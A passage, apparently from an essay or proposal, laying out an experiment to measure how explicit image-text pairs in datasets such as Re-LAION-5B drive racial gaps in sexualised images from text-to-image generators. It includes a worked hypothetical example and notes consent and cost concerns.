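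Each generator would then receive ordinary prompts that differed only in the group they named, and people who did not know which version had made a picture would judge whether it was sexualised. If *S<sub>X</sub>* is the sexualised share for Latina women and *S<sub>W</sub>* the share for white women, the part of the gap that the explicit pairs cause is

$$\text{effect}=(S_X-S_W)_{\text{with explicit pairs}}-(S_X-S_W)_{\text{without explicit pairs}}$$

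Suppose the shares are 30% and 12% with the explicit pairs, and 14% and 10% without them. The gap falls from 18 points to 4, so the explicit pairs account for 14 points. If the gap stayed near 18, the cause would be elsewhere, perhaps in sexualised pictures that are not explicit or in too few ordinary ones.

The team would need to train each version several times, because two models trained on identical data can differ by chance, and generating thousands of pictures from one of them doesn't remove that difference. The team could also generate every picture with and without PickScore to measure whether later training with the reward model reopens a gap that cleaner data had closed.

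Training a large generator many times is expensive, and the experiment would use explicit pictures of women who probably never agreed to this use. A small CLIP model would reduce both problems because it is cheaper to train and can't generate pictures. CommonPool would be unsuitable because its builders removed most explicit images before releasing it. The two versions of Re-LAION-5B, which differ in how much explicit material LAION removed, would work better as a first step. Training the same model on each version would show the effect of removing explicit content for all groups at once, along with the effect of the detector's false alarms.

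OpenAI's comparison of GLIDE models trained on filtered and unfiltered data is the closest to this experiment so far, but it did not cover race. If OpenAI still has both models, it could prompt them for images of Latina, Black, Asian and white women without training new ones.
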